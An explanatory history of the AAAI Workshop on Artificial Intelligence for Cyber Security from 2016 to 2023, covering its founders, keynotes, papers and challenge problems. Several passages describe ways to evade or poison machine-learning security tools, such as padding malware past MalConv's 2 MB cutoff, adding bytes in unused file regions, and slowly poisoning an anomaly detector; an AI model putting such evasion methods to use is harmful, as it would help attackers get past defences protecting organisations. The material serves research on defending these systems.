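# The AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS): Its Founding and Its Editions

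## What is the AICS workshop, and how did it begin in 2016?

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) is a one-day research meeting on using artificial intelligence to defend computer systems. It accompanies the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society whose conference covers all of AI research. AICS first met in Phoenix, Arizona, on 12 February 2016, and most recently in Singapore in January 2026.

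Reviewers for the main AAAI conference reject most submissions. The conference's workshops are smaller, and each covers one subject. Their organisers review papers more lightly and leave room for position papers and unfinished ideas. On 12 and 13 February 2016, AAAI ran fifteen workshops, including AICS, on subjects from computer poker to smart power grids. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) collects the organisers' accounts, including one of AICS by its four co-chairs. The report gives a range of 25 to 65 participants per workshop, with no separate figure for AICS. The 2016 call for papers appears to be no longer online, so the co-chairs' account is the best evidence of what they set out to do.

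### The security tasks

The most debated task in 2016 was intrusion detection, which means watching a network or a machine for signs that someone has broken in. *Active Perception for Cyber Intrusion Detection and Defense* (Benton, Goldman and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the first AICS, describes the two usual kinds of detector. A signature-based detector looks for traces of known attacks, so it misses "zero-day" attacks, which nobody has seen before. An anomaly detector compares activity with a statistical model of normal behaviour, so it also raises alarms over unusual but harmless activity.

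Even a low false-alarm rate can do a lot of damage, because attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless events will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Administrators then start to ignore the warnings or switch the sensors off.

Malware classification is more like ordinary machine learning. An engineer takes files that analysts have labelled malicious or benign, extracts features such as file size or the scripts inside, and trains a model to predict the label of a new file. A related task is to cluster samples into families, so that an analyst who understands one member can understand the others more quickly. A similar classification problem is detecting phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing a password or clicking a harmful link.

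Game theory is useful in security because attackers react to defences. A defender with too few sensors must decide where to put them, knowing that an attacker may study the choice and attack somewhere else. The analyst therefore looks for the defence that works best after the attacker has responded to it. Albrecht and colleagues note in their pages on the poker workshop that by 2016 researchers had applied such models to critical infrastructure and wildlife protection as well as to computer networks.

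Security researchers had been wary of AI for some time. In the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, a 2019 record of talks by specialists, Wenke Lee of the Georgia Institute of Technology recalled that many in the field shied away from it in the 1990s. Lee said that false positives were still a serious problem and that security staff would not trust a model that nobody could explain to them.

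### The founders and MIT Lincoln Laboratory

David Martinez, William Streilein, Kevin M. Carter and Arunesh Sinha co-chaired the first workshop and edited its papers. Martinez and Streilein belonged to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts that the university runs for the US Department of Defense, though the evidence for this is slightly later than 2016. The call for the 2018 edition on EasyChair, a conference submission site, lists both as affiliated with the Laboratory, and the National Academies introduce Martinez as associate head of the Laboratory's Cybersecurity and Information Sciences Division. The co-chairs' report doesn't list affiliations, so Carter's and Sinha's in February 2016 are uncertain.

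The Laboratory did more than supply two chairs. Martinez's talk in the National Academies record drew on a Laboratory study and on a workshop "hosted jointly with" AAAI, which a footnote identifies as the 2016 AICS meeting. Streilein's Laboratory slides, *Teaming with the AI Cyber Warrior* (2018), presented AICS next to a network science symposium whose contact person had a Laboratory address. Richard Lippmann, who sat on the closing panel in Phoenix, also came from the Laboratory. The initiative for the workshop seems to have come largely from the Laboratory, though none of this shows that the Laboratory paid for it or formally owned it.

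When AICS began in 2016, a similar workshop, AISec, was already in its ninth edition. AISec accepted 12 of a record 38 submissions that year (ACM, 2016). The Association for Computing Machinery holds it with its security conference, CCS, so its hosts were security researchers, whereas AICS met among AI researchers. The two workshops had people in common, since Freeman, Mitrokotsa and Sinha (2016) edited the *Proceedings of the 2016 ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* for the Vienna meeting that October.

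### Two keynotes

The co-chairs defined the subject broadly, to include machine learning, game theory, natural language processing, knowledge representation and automated reasoning. They emphasized resilience, a system's ability to keep working under attack, and people and machines working together to achieve it.

George Cybenko of Dartmouth College opened the day with a talk on the security problems that suit AI. Cybenko wanted researchers to work on the full range of defence, from deterring, blocking and detecting attacks to adapting and recovering afterwards. Cybenko attributed much of the growth in vulnerabilities to attackers exploiting how users behave, for example by phishing, and suggested that AI could predict patterns of behaviour so that defenders could deal with a weakness before attackers exploited it.

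Robert Laddaga of Vanderbilt University, who gave the afternoon keynote, was less comfortable about the balance between attackers and defenders, since AI would inevitably improve both. He called for active methods of finding an adversary and for sensors on machines in addition to those on the network. He also called for "terrain shaping", meaning changing the layout of systems to put attackers at a strategic disadvantage rather than only confusing them. He argued that the need for such measures would grow as the harm from attacks moved from lost data and broken machines to lost lives.

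### Nine papers

dblp's *AAAI Workshop* (2016), an entry in a computer-science bibliography, lists nine papers, and AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security* lists the same nine. AAAI Press published them as technical report WS-16-03, an arrangement that later editions changed.

Two papers were about malware. Blake Anderson, David McGrew and Subharthi Paul grouped samples into families and produced descriptions of each family that both people and machines could read. They chose the clusters by integer linear programming, which finds the best solution when the choices are whole numbers. Albrecht and colleagues report good detection with few false positives. Diane Oyen, Anderson and Christine Anderson-Cook worked out which malware descends from which. They used a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies whose arrows never form a loop, which suits a family tree.

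Two other papers dealt with human behaviour. In *Toward Argumentation-Based Cyber Attribution*, Nunes, Shakarian and Simari studied how to identify who carried out an attack. Research on attribution usually lacks ground truth, because nobody knows for certain who the culprit was, so they used data from the capture-the-flag contest at the hacker convention DEFCON. They narrowed the search using prior knowledge about how the actors behave, then applied machine learning to the smaller search space. Bruno Korbar and colleagues modelled how people create, use and remember passwords. They estimated the mental burden with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into another.

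Three short position papers followed. Paulo and Jana Shakarian argued for security tools that learn from human behaviour. Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu used game theory to study how organisations might gain from sharing security information with one another. Marcus Gutierrez and Christopher Kiekintveld wrote about honeypots.

### Choosing honeypots as a bandit problem

A honeypot is a decoy machine or service that looks real to an intruder. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so nearly everything it logs is hostile. But each honeypot has to imitate a particular system, such as a server with a certain operating system and open ports, and it can only catch attacks that would work on that system. Good honeypots are costly, so the defender can run only some of the possible configurations at once.

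Gutierrez and Kiekintveld proposed treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide the coins between trying new machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. Gutierrez and Kiekintveld (2017), in *Adapting with Honeypot Configurations to Detect Evolving Exploits*, set out a model of this kind a year later, and it runs in rounds:

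1. The defender picks which honeypot configurations to deploy, and the attacker picks an exploit, a technique for breaking in.
2. Each exploit requires certain features in its target. The defender knows the features of every configuration but not which exploits would work on it.
3. If a deployed honeypot is vulnerable to the chosen exploit, the defender detects the attack and gains a payoff. If not, the defender takes a loss. Both depend on the value of the real systems affected and on the exploit's current value.
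4. New exploits may appear at the end of the round, and the value of old ones changes. An exploit is most dangerous while only its discoverer knows it, and it fades as patches spread.

They tried two standard bandit algorithms. The textbook version of Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) gives each option the score m + √(2 ln t / n), where m is the option's average reward, n is the number of times the defender has tried it, and t is the number of rounds played. The second term is larger for options with few trials, so the defender keeps returning to them. EXP3 instead chooses at random, giving higher odds to options that have earned more reward, and its designers built it for settings where an opponent may be working against the player.

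Gutierrez and Kiekintveld measured regret, the gap between a defender's expected payoff and that of the best configuration in each round. Both algorithms beat defenders who chose at random or stuck to one configuration. An extended UCB did best. After each detection, it updated its estimates for every configuration that could have caught the same exploit. The defender must therefore be able to work out, after detecting an exploit, which other configurations it would have worked on. The attacker was simulated and learned from the defender's past play, so the results support the method against that kind of opponent, but it was not tested against human intruders.

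### A shared vocabulary for security data

Security data comes from many tools in many formats, so a program cannot easily tell when two records concern the same thing. To address this, *UCO* (Syed, Padia and colleagues, 2016) presents the Unified Cybersecurity Ontology, a formal vocabulary of security concepts and the relations between them. Its 106 classes include attackers, means of attack, consequences and exploits.

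The ontology stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and gives everything a unique identifier, because a string like "Georgia" could mean either the country or the US state. An industry format, STIX, already covered much of the same information, but its files use XML, which does not support automated reasoning. Syed and colleagues rebuilt STIX in a language based on formal logic, so that a reasoning program can find contradictions between sources and apply an analyst's rules. Under one of their rules, the program infers a possible attack when online text describes an exploit for a certain product, a scanner logs the matching process on a local machine, and that machine opens an outbound port.

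They also linked the ontology to general knowledge bases such as DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. Their prototype worked as follows:

1. A program extracted entities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and turned them into triples.
2. A mapping stated that, for instance, "acrobat reader" in the security data is the same thing as Adobe Acrobat in DBpedia.
3. A server held the triples and the mappings and answered queries across both.

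An analyst could now search for every known flaw in PDF readers. This was not possible with the vulnerability records alone, because they list products without their software type. Another query counted flaws by vendor, to help an organisation that was thinking of switching, and returned 864 for Opera Software and 74 for Adobe Systems. Those numbers come from a sample of the database, and raw counts are a poor guide to risk anyway because they don't reflect how serious each flaw is. The prototype shows that the queries run, but Syed and colleagues did not test whether analysts make better decisions with them.

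### Following up cheap alarms

The other afternoon paper was also about false alarms. Benton and colleagues proposed "active perception", an idea from computer vision and neuroscience. Inaccurate sensors that need few resources first flag suspicious activity, and the system then directs accurate, more resource-intensive sensors at it before alerting an analyst. They used decision theory to determine when a further look is worthwhile. The value of an observation ω for a decision D is EU(D | ω) − EU(D), the expected usefulness of the decision with the observation minus its expected usefulness without it. Calculating this exactly is infeasible on a large network, so they used approximations.

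Benton and colleagues based their example loosely on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. A workstation starts probing servers. The cause could be an intruder or just a badly configured program, and quarantining the workstation by mistake would deprive the organisation of a working machine. The system first searches past alerts, which takes few resources, and then inspects the workstation itself, where it finds an unauthorised process with full privileges. This was a scripted demonstration. They had prototyped the placement of sensors and the follow-up of uncertain alerts, but had yet to build the follow-up into their full defence system.

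### The closing panel

The day ended with a panel on "AI and Cyber Operations: Challenges of Community Acceptance". Lippmann was on the panel with Vern Paxson of the University of California at Berkeley, Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California. They discussed AI as a set of security tools, including language processing and game theory.

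The biggest challenge they identified was that the domain changes quickly, in ways that are very hard to model. Statisticians call this nonstationarity. A model learns from past data and works to the extent that future data resembles it. Attackers reduce that resemblance, deliberately when they can, by abandoning tools that get caught and writing new ones. The defended network also changes as people install software and change their habits. A detector may therefore score well on last year's records and fail on this year's traffic.

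Paxson stressed that his views on the limits of machine learning in security were specific to intrusion detection, which suffers from these difficulties. The panel is therefore not evidence that machine learning fails in security generally.

The panellists favoured AI as a "force multiplier and decision support tool" for human defenders, with a person in the loop, over full automation. The National Academies record that Martinez later turned this preference into a rule for dividing the work. A human should decide when confidence in the machine is low and a mistake would have serious consequences. The machine can decide alone when confidence is high and little is at stake, as in spam filtering, and a human decides the cases in between with the machine's help. One of Martinez's examples was a model that ranked documents for security analysts. Only 1% of the documents they had been examining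 were relevant to their work, compared with 80% of the smaller pool the model picked out. Martinez gave no figure for the relevant documents the model missed.

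## What did the editions from 2017 to 2020 concentrate on?

The second edition, in 2017, had no recorded special theme. The organisers then emphasised connected devices in 2018, attacks on machine learning in 2019, and human-machine teaming in 2020. The papers followed these themes only loosely.

### 2017: game theory and an industry panel

AICS met again at the AAAI-17 workshops in San Francisco on 4 and 5 February 2017. AAAI (2017) includes it in the list of that year's workshop papers. *Reports of the Workshops of the 31st AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Anderson, Barták and colleagues, 2017) reports a 44% rise in attendance since Phoenix but gives no headcount. Streilein, Martinez and Sinha stayed on as organisers, and Robert Laddaga and Neal Wagner joined them.

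Three of the nine papers used game theory. One presented a bandit method for choosing honeypots, evidently the model that Gutierrez and Kiekintveld developed from their 2016 position paper. Another showed which alerts a defender should examine first when an attacker sets off misleading ones to escape detection. The third used a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first, to study botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that smuggle data out of an organisation.

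Milind Tambe's afternoon keynote was about game theory too. Tambe looked back on ten years of security games since ARMOR, a system that randomised police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The main lesson was that people adopt such a system only if its designers understand the constraints its users work under. In the morning, Howard Shrobe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had argued that attacking takes much less effort than defending. Shrobe wanted to combine symbolic reasoning with statistical learning in one architecture that would predict attacks, prevent them, detect them sooner and help systems recover.

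The workshop also set its first challenge problem, which was to detect threats using methods that draw on specialist knowledge of cyber security. Participants discussed how to handle heavily imbalanced data. If attacks are a tiny share of the examples, a program can score well by labelling everything harmless. Anderson and colleagues mention a baseline solution but no winner.

The closing panel had industry speakers from LinkedIn, Galois, Diffeo, CrowdStrike and Akamai. They said AI security tools can never be infallible and the hardest part is modelling an environment that changes so fast, as the 2016 panel had also concluded. Companies hold the data researchers need, but sharing it raises legal and practical problems. The panellists suggested internships and partnerships to build enough trust to share data. CrowdStrike, a security company, sponsored the next two challenge problems.

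### 2018: connected devices

More than 50 people came to the third workshop, in New Orleans on 3 February 2018. Four of its six organisers worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory: Streilein, Martinez, Wagner and Cem Sahin. The other two were Shrobe and Sinha.

The emphasis was on mobile devices and the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. In the call on EasyChair's *AICS 2018* page, the organisers reasoned that the sensors and computing power that make these devices useful also give attackers new openings, and that an infection can spread from one device to others. They saw three uses for AI:

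- One person usually uses a phone, so a program can learn that person's habits and flag unusual behaviour.
- Analysing a device's web of connections, such as its owner's social contacts or the links on a web page, can expose malicious sites.
- Comparing several sources of data can help establish whether information from a suspect device is genuine.

Few papers took up the theme. Of the ten that AAAI lists, only one has the Internet of Things in its title. It described a way to send hidden messages between devices that existing protocols do not detect, and set a mathematical limit on how much such a channel can carry. The panel kept closer to the theme. According to Bouchard, Bouchard and colleagues (2018), in *Reports of the Workshops of the 32nd AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, the panellists discussed how attackers use insecure devices to mount larger attacks on critical infrastructure,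 and whether market forces or regulation would fix this.

Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University gave the morning keynote, a history of machine learning in security from early fraud detection onwards. Trung Tran of the University of Maryland addressed the imbalance that Shrobe had described the year before. Because a persistent attacker will eventually get in, Tran proposed letting attackers in under controlled conditions so that defenders could learn their motives and methods and act first.

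The challenge problem, sponsored by CrowdStrike, was to detect unreliable news articles and had little to do with connected devices. Participants received real articles from the internet, labelled "reliable" or "unreliable" according to a published list of unreliable news sources. The winning paper compared several language-processing methods and favoured hierarchical attention networks. These networks represent each sentence using its words, then the article using its sentences, and learn how much weight to give each word and sentence. Because the labels depended on the source, a program could do well by recognising an outlet's style without judging whether an article was true.

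### Reading a whole program as bytes

The 2018 paper with the clearest later influence, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017), came from the final session and had been posted online the previous October. Its researchers, from a government laboratory, the chip maker NVIDIA, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, tried to do without the hand-picked features that malware classifiers usually rely on. Their neural network, MalConv, takes in the raw bytes of a Windows program and learns its own features from them.

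The difficulty is length. A sentence has a few dozen words, but a program can run to more than two million bytes, and a method that compared every byte with every other would need about four trillion comparisons. The bytes also mean different things in different places: some are instructions, others text or images. MalConv's workload grows only in proportion to the length of the file. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) gives the details of the design:

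1. The network reads up to 2 MB of a file. It pads shorter files with a special token and cuts off the rest of longer ones.
2. It turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding. A byte's numerical value says little about its meaning, so byte 100 need not resemble byte 101.
3. It divides the file into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap, about 4,000 of them for a full 2 MB. In each window, 128 filters look for patterns they have learned, and a "gate" controls how much of each response passes through.
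4. For each filter, it keeps only the strongest response from anywhere in the file. This step, max pooling, reduces the whole program to 128 numbers.
5. A final layer combines these numbers into a verdict.

Because each of the 128 numbers comes from a particular window, an analyst can trace a verdict back to the parts of the file that produced it. This partly answers the old complaint that security staff will not trust a model nobody can explain. However, training was harder than usual. Batch normalisation, a standard technique that steadies a network's learning by rescaling the values inside it, seemed to interfere.

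Bouchard and colleagues report that the network outperformed methods that count short byte sequences and methods that read only the header, the block at the start of a Windows program that describes its layout. However, the network reads the "whole EXE" of the title only for files of up to 2 MB, so an attacker could put harmful code beyond the cut-off. Another weakness is that max pooling ignores where a pattern occurs. Bytes that an attacker adds in an unused part of the file can therefore change the verdict without changing what the program does.

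MalConv became a standard baseline, and most of the attacks on Windows detectors that *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) discusses targeted it. A successor, MalConv2, handles files of up to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024). By the time of *Bytes to Threats* (2026), researchers had moved on to transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

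### 2019: attacks on machine learning

Three of the 2018 papers had already dealt with adversarial learning, the study of how to attack and defend machine-learning systems. In one, the attackers trained a stand-in for a malware detector they could not see into, then used it to craft malware that the real detector missed. The organisers made this subject the emphasis of the next edition, held in Honolulu during AAAI-19's workshop days of 27 and 28 January 2019. In the call that AAAI published, they distinguished three kinds of attack:

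- Data poisoning adds wrongly labelled examples to the training data, so that the system learns the wrong lesson.
- Evasion changes an input just enough to make a trained system misclassify it.
- Inference attacks query a system repeatedly with borderline cases to find out where it draws the line between classes.

Streilein, Martinez, Shrobe and Sinha ran the workshop with Jason Matterer of the Laboratory and Una-May O'Reilly of MIT. Craig Knoblock of the University of Southern California opened the day with a talk on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked entities, and their use in forecasting threats. O'Reilly gave the afternoon keynote, on generating malware that evades detectors but still works, and on anticipating real attacks by letting simulated attackers and defenders evolve against each other.

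One paper presented a defence against audio recordings altered in ways that people cannot hear but that mislead speech-recognition software. The defence ran each recording through several recognition systems and used their combined output to decide whether someone had tampered with it. Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), in *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*, give its detection accuracy as above 98.6%. Two morning papers used game theory to defend against more traditional threats than attacks on AI. One of them addressed "watering hole" attacks, in which an intruder infects a website that the intended victims are likely to visit.

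A panel called "Thirsty in the Age of Plenty" again discussed the shortage of usable data. The panellists wanted data from realistic live environments. They also wanted a definition of successful network defence, without which it is hard to tell whether one method works better than another.

### The malware challenge

CrowdStrike sponsored the challenge problem again, and this time the task matched the theme. Entrants had to identify the type of a malware sample after someone had tampered with it to mislead the classifier. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the task and their entry in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples*.

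The organisers supplied 12,536 samples for training and 3,133 for testing, each a virus, worm, trojan, packed malware or adware. They had run the samples and recorded their API calls, the requests that a program makes to Windows. The features were single calls, pairs of calls and runs of three, 106,428 in all. The organisers replaced the names of the calls and classes with numbers, so competitors could not use the specialist knowledge that the 2017 challenge had called for. They also kept the test labels and the methods of tampering secret. Some features in the first test set had negative values, an obvious sign of tampering, and the organisers then issued a corrected version.

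A program that always guessed the largest class would have been right on 69% of the training data. On untampered training data, an ordinary neural network reached 93.2% accuracy. Its macro F1 score, which weights all classes equally, was 85.5%.

Li and colleagues combined several defences. They first reduced each feature to 0 or 1, so that an attacker could only switch features on or off and gained nothing from making a count slightly larger. Next they used adversarial training, which prepares a network for tampering by including tampered examples in its training. Their objective was

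min_θ E[ max_δ L(F(x + δ), y) + L(F(x), y) ].

Here F is the network, θ its adjustable parameters, x a sample's features, y its true class, and L a measure of error. The inner maximum finds the change δ, within a size limit, that increases the error most. The outer minimum then adjusts θ to make the error on both the changed and the original sample as small as possible. An attacker who knows only part of the system cannot do more harm than one who knows all of it and finds the worst permitted change, so a defence against that change protects against both attackers. In practice, Li and colleagues could only approximate the worst change, by following the slope of the error.

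They trained ten networks, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their predictions. Six of the networks also had a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a clean sample from a corrupted one and so becomes less sensitive to small changes. They did not have the malware itself, so they could not check whether the tampered examples used in training still worked as malware.

Barash and colleagues do not name the winning team, but they say it used an ensemble of classifiers trained on transformed data and presented its approach as a series of principles and a general framework. This description closely matches Li and colleagues' entry. Barash and colleagues give no scores, so the winning margin is unclear. In a later journal version of their work, *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), Li's team still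 described the field as having no effective defences against such attacks.

### 2020: human-machine teaming

The fifth workshop met in New York on 8 February 2020, according to AAAI's schedule. It emphasised human-machine teaming, in which human analysts and AI tools divide security work so that each supports the other. In the abstract of *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) Workshop 2020* (Ross, Sinha and colleagues, 2020), the editors asked how to characterise such teams and put them to work.

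The 2016 panel had already argued for keeping a person in the loop, and two of the 2018 papers show what this can mean in practice. One described a system that looked for attacks in several kinds of data at once and used analysts' feedback to reduce its false alarms. The other helped experts label security data by active learning, in which the program chooses the examples whose labels would improve it the most. This saves the expert from labelling thousands of routine cases, and users in the paper's studies responded very favourably.

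Much less is known about the 2020 meeting itself. *The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence 2020 Workshop Program* (Bang, Barash and colleagues, 2020) notes only that the AICS organisers submitted no report. It is therefore uncertain who gave the keynotes, how many people attended, and whether there was a panel or a challenge problem.

### Where to find the papers

AAAI published the papers from the first three editions in its digital library, with the 2016 and 2017 collections as technical reports WS-16-03 and WS-17-04. From 2019 the organisers used arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their own papers. Ross and colleagues posted the 2020 volume, an index with no PDF of its own, the day before the workshop and revised it that June.

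A reader who searches AAAI's library will therefore find the papers up to 2018 and may wrongly conclude that the series ended there. For later years, a reader can start with the index or the title of a particular paper. Authors can also revise what they post on arXiv, so the version online may differ from the one they presented. The organisers were still using arXiv two years later, when Holt, Raff and colleagues (2022) edited *Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security (AICS) Workshop at AAAI*. Raff had also led the whole-file malware paper.

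## What happened to the workshop during the pandemic and up to 2023?

AICS did not meet in 2021. It returned online in March 2022 and in person, in Washington, DC, in February 2023. In the calls for both years, the organisers complained that few people were using AI in real security work. The special focus in 2022 was medicine, and in 2023 it was attacks that work by deceiving people.

### 2021: no AICS, but a similar workshop

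AAAI moved its 2021 conference online and ran 26 workshops on 8 and 9 February. AICS was not among them. The closest title in AAAI's full list is "Towards Robust, Secure and Efficient Machine Learning", and a later report by Aakur, Aha and colleagues in AAAI's online magazine lists the same 26. A year later, in the report on the 2022 workshops by Aha, Alderucci and colleagues, the AICS organisers wrote that the 2021 meeting "could not be organized due to COVID related difficulties". They did not say what the difficulties were, but the lack of a venue was probably not the only one, since 26 other workshops met online.

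Several of the same people did take part in a similar workshop, held online on 29 April 2021 as part of the data mining conference of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM). Its proceedings, *AI/ML for Cybersecurity* (Emanuello, Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021), list ten papers and eight editors. Three of the editors, William Streilein, Una-May O'Reilly and Dennis Ross, had worked on earlier editions of AICS, and two more, Ahmad Ridley and Diane Staheli, co-chaired the next edition of AICS. David Martinez, whom the National Academies credit with founding AICS, had agreed to speak, as had George Cybenko, who gave the first AICS keynote in 2016.

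The SIAM workshop also covered familiar subjects. In their call for papers, *AI4CS-SDM2021*, the organisers of the AI/ML for Cybersecurity Workshop asked for four-page papers on intrusion detection, explainable AI, attacks on machine learning and the effect of AI on human decisions, among other topics. Two of the ten papers dealt with threat hunting, the search for intruders who have not set off an alarm. Another looked for groups of addresses belonging to botnets by applying language-processing methods to the commands that intruders had typed into honeypots. The organisers did not present the workshop as a replacement for AICS in the call or the proceedings, and AICS did not count it as one of its editions. Aha and colleagues call the 2022 AICS meeting the sixth, which is correct only if 2021 is left out.

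### 2022: planned for Vancouver, held online

The AICS organisers expected to meet in Vancouver in 2022, but AAAI held the entire workshop programme online, as Aha and colleagues report. AAAI's *CfP*, the call that circulated in 2021, gives Vancouver as the location and 12 November 2021 as the deadline for papers. A programme page on AAAI's website (AAAI, 2023) still lists AICS as a two-day event at the Vancouver Convention Centre, but AAAI's later schedule lists it only on Tuesday 1 March 2022. As in 2020, the papers went on arXiv just before the meeting. Holt and colleagues posted the volume on 28 February and revised it the next day.

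The call lists eleven organisers, up from six in 2018 and 2019. Streilein, Staheli, Ross and Allan Wollaber came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Ridley worked at the National Security Agency, James Holt at the Laboratory for Physical Sciences and Edward Raff at Booz Allen Hamilton. The university members were Arunesh Sinha of Singapore Management University, Milind Tambe of Harvard, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University in Saint Louis and Tamara Broderick of MIT. Aha and colleagues list everyone except Broderick as a co-chair of the actual meeting. Martinez was no longer an organiser.

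An average of 70 to 80 people attended, more than the 50 or so who came to New Orleans in 2018, though joining a video call takes much less effort than flying to a conference.

### Five obstacles to using AI

The organisers wrote in the 2022 call that AI techniques were "still not widely adopted in the real world", and gave five reasons.

The first was that AI for security had no certification. A government office buying encryption software can insist on a product that an independent laboratory has tested against a published standard. Such a test is harder to design for a malware classifier, because malware keeps changing and the laboratory would have to retest the model whenever the vendor retrained it.

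Second, researchers had done little formal study of practical constraints such as power, memory and storage. A detector that runs well on a laboratory server may be useless on a hospital's infusion pump, which has a small processor and sometimes runs on a battery. If a paper reports only accuracy, a hospital can't tell whether the method would run on its equipment.

The third reason was that AI systems had known vulnerabilities, the theme of the 2019 edition. For example, an intruder could poison an anomaly detector that keeps updating its model of normal traffic by smuggling data out in slowly growing amounts, or evade it by disguising the transfer as a routine backup.

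Fourth, security analysts did not get meaningful explanations. If an alert gives only a risk score of 0.93 for a laptop, the analyst doesn't know whether to check a login, a file or a running program. The organisers also invited papers on the "vulnerability of explanations", since an attacker who can fool a classifier may also be able to make its explanation misleading.

The last reason was that analysts did not trust AI tools, as can happen after a long run of false alarms.

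The fifth obstacle, analysts' distrust, is partly a result of the others, since certification, better resistance to attack and useful explanations would all give analysts grounds for trust. But if an attacker can get past a classifier by adding a few bytes to a file, analysts are right to double-check its results, and persuading them to trust it more would make the network less safe.

Misty Blowers gave the opening keynote on the obstacles to adopting AI in the US Department of Defense. She included data quality, an obstacle the call had left out. Panellists at earlier editions had also complained about data. Blowers wanted a single architecture covering every stage of an AI system, so that there would be no weak links and a military mission could continue under attack.

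### The biomedical theme

The organisers gave the 2022 call a special focus on the biomedical field, where they had seen criminals step up health-related phishing, misinformation and intrusions into health infrastructure. By then, Streilein's work at the Laboratory had moved from cyber security towards biodefence and health, which may have influenced the choice.

They described three kinds of problem:

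- Health records, genetic material and intellectual property need protection. A stolen genome is worse than a stolen password in one respect, because its owner can't change it.
- Defences that use network and mobile data have to respect privacy and data ownership. A phone's location history might help to expose a fraudulent login to a patient's account, for instance, but it also shows which clinics the patient visits.
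- AI used in biology needs defending against automated attacks on a large scale. Someone might, for example, alter medical scans so that a diagnostic program misreads them.

The theme had little visible effect on the programme. Aha and colleagues describe nine papers, none of them specifically about medicine or biology.

### What the 2022 speakers presented

Some of the papers did address the obstacles in the call. One used dropout Bayesian neural networks to recognise inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. These networks process the same input several times with different parts switched off, and a wide spread in the answers indicates that the model's prediction is uncertain. The researchers tested the technique on several datasets, including one for malware detection. Such a tool could pass unfamiliar cases to a person, which fits Martinez's rule for dividing the work between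 people and machines.

According to Aha and colleagues, another paper presented a malware dataset three times as large as any earlier one of its kind. Its labels also linked samples to published threat reports and recorded the different names used for each malware family. Without these aliases, a program may treat one family as several.

Two papers dealt with manipulation by an attacker. In the first, an attacker in a repeated game learned to mislead a defender who was trying to learn from the attacker's behaviour. The attacker gained significantly in the experiments, which is a problem for any defence that adapts to what it observes. The second was about classifiers for "engagement bait", social media posts that solicit likes and shares. People who write such posts can alter the text slightly to avoid detection. The researchers represented words as numbers in a way that made these changes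 much less effective.

Aha and colleagues report early-stage deployment for only one of the nine systems. It looked for anomalies, which rare attacks can cause, in fibre-optic networks. It used an autoencoder trained on normal readings, so a reading that it reconstructed badly was probably abnormal.

Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari gave the second keynote, on the history of adversarial attacks and what they mean for malware detection. An attacker can change almost any pixel in a photograph without ruining it, but changing the wrong byte in a program may stop it from running. This makes it harder to find a version of the program that both works and evades the detector. Biggio also explained that how researchers search for that version affects whether the attack succeeds. A defence may look strong only because researchers tested it with a weak attack, so they need to build strong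 attacks to develop defences that work.

### A contest for automated defenders

The day ended with the results of the first CAGE challenge, a contest in autonomous cyber defence. The challenge came from outside AICS, from The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US share defence research. The challenge's organisers had introduced it at another AI workshop in 2021. Ridley presented it at AICS with Damian Marriott, a researcher in the Australian government's defence science organisation.

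Entrants trained programs to defend a simulated network using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The judges ranked entries by total reward, and Mindrake, an academic team from the UK, won. The aim was quite different from that of the 2016 panel, which had favoured tools that support human defenders over full automation. The ranking measures performance in the simulation, but a real network could differ in ways that matter.

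### 2023: attacks on people

The workshop met in person again on 14 February 2023, in Room 143A of the Walter E. Washington Convention Center, according to AAAI's schedule. The call AAAI published lists seven organisers: Holt, Raff, Ridley, Ross, Sinha, Staheli and Wollaber. Streilein had left, so Sinha was the only one of the four founding co-chairs still involved.

The special focus was social attacks, which target a person to get into a system. The organisers argued that criminals were increasingly using phishing and misinformation because hardware and cryptography had become harder to break. They added that large-scale attacks of this kind are cheap and "need only succeed for a tiny fraction of all attempts".

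If an attacker sends N messages at a cost of c each, a fraction p of them succeed, and each success brings in v, the expected profit is N(pv − c). The campaign makes money whenever p is greater than c/v. If a message costs a hundredth of a cent and a victim loses $100, the attacker breaks even with one success in a million. If a filter blocks 99% of the messages, one in 10,000 of those that get through must succeed, which may still be easy to achieve.

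The problem is worse for an organisation that a single mistake can compromise. If each of its n employees independently has a probability p of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 employees and a probability of 1% each, that chance is more than 99%. Training staff reduces mistakes but is unlikely to eliminate them. The organisers therefore wanted AI tools that would keep working when people made errors and that attackers could not manipulate.

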